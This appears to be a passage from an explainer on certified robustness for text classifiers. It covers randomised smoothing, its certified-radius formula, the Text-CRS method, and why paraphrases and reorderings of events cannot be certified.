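Randomised smoothing can certify any classifier, including BERT, because it uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes many noisy copies of a text, has the classifier label each one, and returns the most common label. A small change to the text can shift the vote only slightly, so it can't change the returned label when the majority is clear.

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the label cannot change as long as the attacker moves the text's vectors by less than

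R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most common labels among the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If 90% of the copies of the restaurant review come out positive and 10% negative, R is 1.28σ. If the split is 60% to 40%, R is 0.25σ.

More noise increases σ but also makes the copies harder to classify, which brings the vote closer to even and lowers accuracy on normal texts. Smoothing is also slow because the classifier has to label many copies of every text.

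Most earlier smoothing methods for text covered only synonym replacement. Text-CRS uses a different kind of noise for each of four operations.

| Operation | Noise |
|---|---|
| Substitution | Random replacement, with close synonyms more likely than distant ones |
| Reordering | Random new positions for the words |
| Insertion | Gaussian noise on the word vectors |
| Deletion | Random removal of words, by setting their vectors to zero |

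Insertion and deletion are hard to certify against because they shift every later word. Text-CRS solves this by padding the end of every text with blank tokens to a fixed length. Inserting a word then means moving a blank into the text and changing its vector, so the proof needs to handle only moves and vector changes. The insertion certificate can also cover deletion, reordering and synonym substitution.

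Text-CRS reached an average certified accuracy of 81.7% across five attacks in tests with an LSTM and BERT on news, Amazon reviews and film reviews. Its guarantee is the broadest of the defences described here, but it covers only changes to individual words within the certified radius.

A certificate also doesn't establish whether the label should stay the same. If a review ends "We will not go back", deleting "not" reverses the verdict. A classifier with a deletion certificate for that review must keep the same label after the change, even though that label may now be wrong.

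### Why paraphrases and reordered events have no certificate

Every robustness certificate starts from a precise description of the permitted changes, such as a list of allowed synonyms or a maximum number of deleted words. Nobody has a comparable description of all the possible paraphrases of a text.

Edit distance cannot provide a certificate that covers paraphrases but excludes changes in meaning. A certificate broad enough to cover the fresh-bowl paraphrase, at eight edits, would also cover "We will not go back", and the classifier would have to label both versions positive. Distances between sentence vectors have the same weakness. A developer can test the classifier on 1,000 generated paraphrases, but the results cannot prove that it will classify another one correctly.

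Robustness to reordered events is easy to prove, but there is no specification of which reorderings should leave the label unchanged. A classifier that adds up word weights ignores order, so its prediction is guaranteed to stay the same however the events are arranged. This guarantee also covers the version of the restaurant review that ends with the cold soup, whose correct label is in doubt.

The safer kind of reordering, which keeps events in chronological order, also needs new verb forms and linking words, so a certificate for moving words does not cover it. Someone would have to decide which orders deserve the original label before certifying only those, and even a ten-sentence text has millions of possible orders.
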